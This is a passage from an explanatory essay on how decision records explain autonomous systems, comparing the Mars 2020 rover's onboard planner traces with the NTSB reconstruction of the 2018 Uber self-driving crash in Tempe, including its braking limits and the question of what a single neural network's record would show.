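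Another requirement shows how easily an operator could misread a faithful trace. Operators can make an activity depend on another activity, X, not having been scheduled. If X doesn't exist in the current plan or the previous two plans, the software treats this condition as false, even though X hasn't been scheduled. A trace could correctly record that the condition failed, but an operator who didn't know about this special case would naturally conclude that X had been scheduled.

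Experienced operators also expected the rover to plan better than it did. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, report that a person might expect it to reduce the time it spends heated or awake. The planner nearly always starts an activity as early as the limits permit, even if that wastes energy, and doesn't look for the best schedule. An operator who assumed that an early start saved energy would have a plausible but false explanation. The team trained people to expect early starts instead.

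Heating was the hardest part to understand. The engineers had built workarounds for hardware and software limits into the planner, and operators couldn't see them, so the rover sometimes seemed to disobey the laws of physics. The mission also used three power models that nobody had yet reconciled.

Chien (2025), an earlier talk also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes another step that could puzzle operators. If a heated activity can shift by less than 15 minutes, the planning software on Earth adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover wakes and warms up with time to spare. The planner's trace can show that the rover woke for the helper activity, but not why the helper was in the plan. Similarly, MYCIN's trace could not show why its rule about alcoholism included a clause about age.

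The power model on Earth is also too pessimistic. Operators can mark an activity as optional, so that the rover performs it only if it has the time and energy. Hazelrig and colleagues found that the rover often had energy for these activities when the model predicted that it would not. In Chien's informal count, 96% of them ran successfully over more than 300 Martian days. "Not enough energy" may therefore correctly explain why Copilot rejected an activity without reliably predicting whether the rover will have enough energy on Mars.

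Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system in its first year and a half, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six concerned failed activities. A breakdown, apparently of these six, attributes 3.5 to flawed heating data, 1.5 to the flight software and one to a ground process. The halves are apparently there because one failure had two causes. None of the anomalies made the team return to the old system.

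Engineers could evidently trace these failures to particular causes, but Waldram doesn't report whether Crosscheck or test_gen helped. More than half the causes were in the data the planner used. If a table gives the wrong warm-up time for a motor, the trace will correctly show that the warm-up didn't fit, but somebody still has to find the error in the table.

### The Uber crash, second by second

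On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. Its software used data from lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras to detect objects and label each one a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Later stages used the labels to predict where the objects would go and to plan the car's movements.

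The car recorded these labels, predictions and plans. Investigators at the NTSB, the US transport safety board, used the records to build a timeline, from which these entries come:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
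| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but kept mispredicting her path. She was crossing the road steadily, but whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted that an object labeled "other" would stay where it was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to make a new prediction, it usually predicted that she would follow the lane she was in.

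At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then began what Uber called *action suppression*, a one-second period in which it withheld braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently.

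The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the delay ended, and planned to slow down gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, and she took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

### Two rules that each prevented hard braking

Even if Uber had not added the delay, the car might not have braked hard. Another rule allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permitted only if this would avoid the collision altogether, not if it would merely make the collision less severe.

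Uber limited braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², and limited how quickly the deceleration could build up to 5 m/s³. With the second limit, $j$, the speed lost in the last 1.2 seconds would have been roughly

$$\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5\times 1.2^2 = 3.6\ \text{m/s}$$

This is about 8 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 mph. By the time the software recognized the emergency, the car could no longer stop in time within the software's limits. Without the delay, the remaining rules would therefore have produced an alert and a gradual slowdown a second earlier, but not hard braking. The earlier alert might have helped if the operator had reacted quickly.

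This is the same problem as in the car with two braking rules. An engineer could check for it in the same way, by rerunning the software with only the delay removed, but the NTSB doesn't report such a run.

Uber replayed the sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that this version would have labelled the woman a pedestrian at a distance of about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version remembered an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It also no longer delayed braking, could brake to reduce the severity of a crash and could increase its braking faster. The replay is evidence that the new version would have handled this situation much better, but it can't show which change was responsible. It also comes from Uber, which had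 an interest in the result.

### What the records could and couldn't settle

The records can rule out an explanation that fits the car's behaviour. The car had begun to slow slightly before the software recognized the emergency. The software had planned this deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact because the car was due to turn right at the next junction, but a witness might have thought the car was reacting to the woman.

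The records are much less helpful on why the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this at least partly to her crossing away from a crosswalk, and adds that the design did not allow for jaywalkers. But the NTSB's full accident report says that crosswalks affected a pedestrian's predicted path, not the choice of label, and that the software could predict that someone would cross elsewhere if it consistently labelled that person a pedestrian. Like the rule robot's trace, the timeline shows what followed from the labels but not how the sensor data led to them.

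Investigators also had to look beyond the log of decisions, because a log of the steps that ran would not show that a second system might have braked if it had been on. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritize between commands from two systems.

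The software's decision does not fully explain the crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that Uber rarely checked whether its operators were following procedures, and that Uber had made this problem worse by removing the second operator from its test cars. The NTSB recommended safety assessments, risk management plans and better oversight of testing, but did not recommend that companies record their software's decisions or explain them faithfully. Investigators could reconstruct the software's decision in this case because Uber had kept detailed data and provided it.

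### If one network had driven the car

If a single neural network had turned the camera images directly into steering and braking commands, and the car had recorded only the images and commands, investigators would have known that the car hadn't braked for the woman. They couldn't have told from the record whether the network had failed to detect her, misclassified her as a vehicle or predicted that she would stop.

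Investigators could still run experiments if they had the images and the network. They might remove the woman from the images, or vary her position, her speed or the bicycle, and see whether the commands changed. They could also train a probe to detect "pedestrian" in the network's activations, but as the Sokoban experiments showed, a probe can find information that has little effect on the action.

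Uber's labels are stronger evidence than a probe's output because later stages of the software used them. The change from "bicycle" to "other", for example, changed the predicted path. Designers could make a single network output a list of objects too, but that alone wouldn't show that the steering depended on the list. The same doubt applies to driving models that write out their reasoning. The list of objects would be equally strong evidence only if the designers made the steering use it and checked that the network couldn't get the same information by another route.

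The Uber crash happened even though the software's steps were readable. An engineer could have looked up beforehand what the software did with an object's history when its label changed, but a record makes a fault easier to find only if someone looks for it.

One scheduler and one crash are also a narrow basis for comparing kinds of agent. The rover's planner can take up to a minute to arrange activities that people have already described in symbols, while Uber's software had about five seconds to interpret a dark road. Crosscheck's explanations may be clearer partly because its task is easier. Both organizations also kept unusually detailed data, one for a flagship space mission and the other to develop a test vehicle. If a car doesn't save its inputs, investigators can't rerun its decision, whether it used rules or a neural network.
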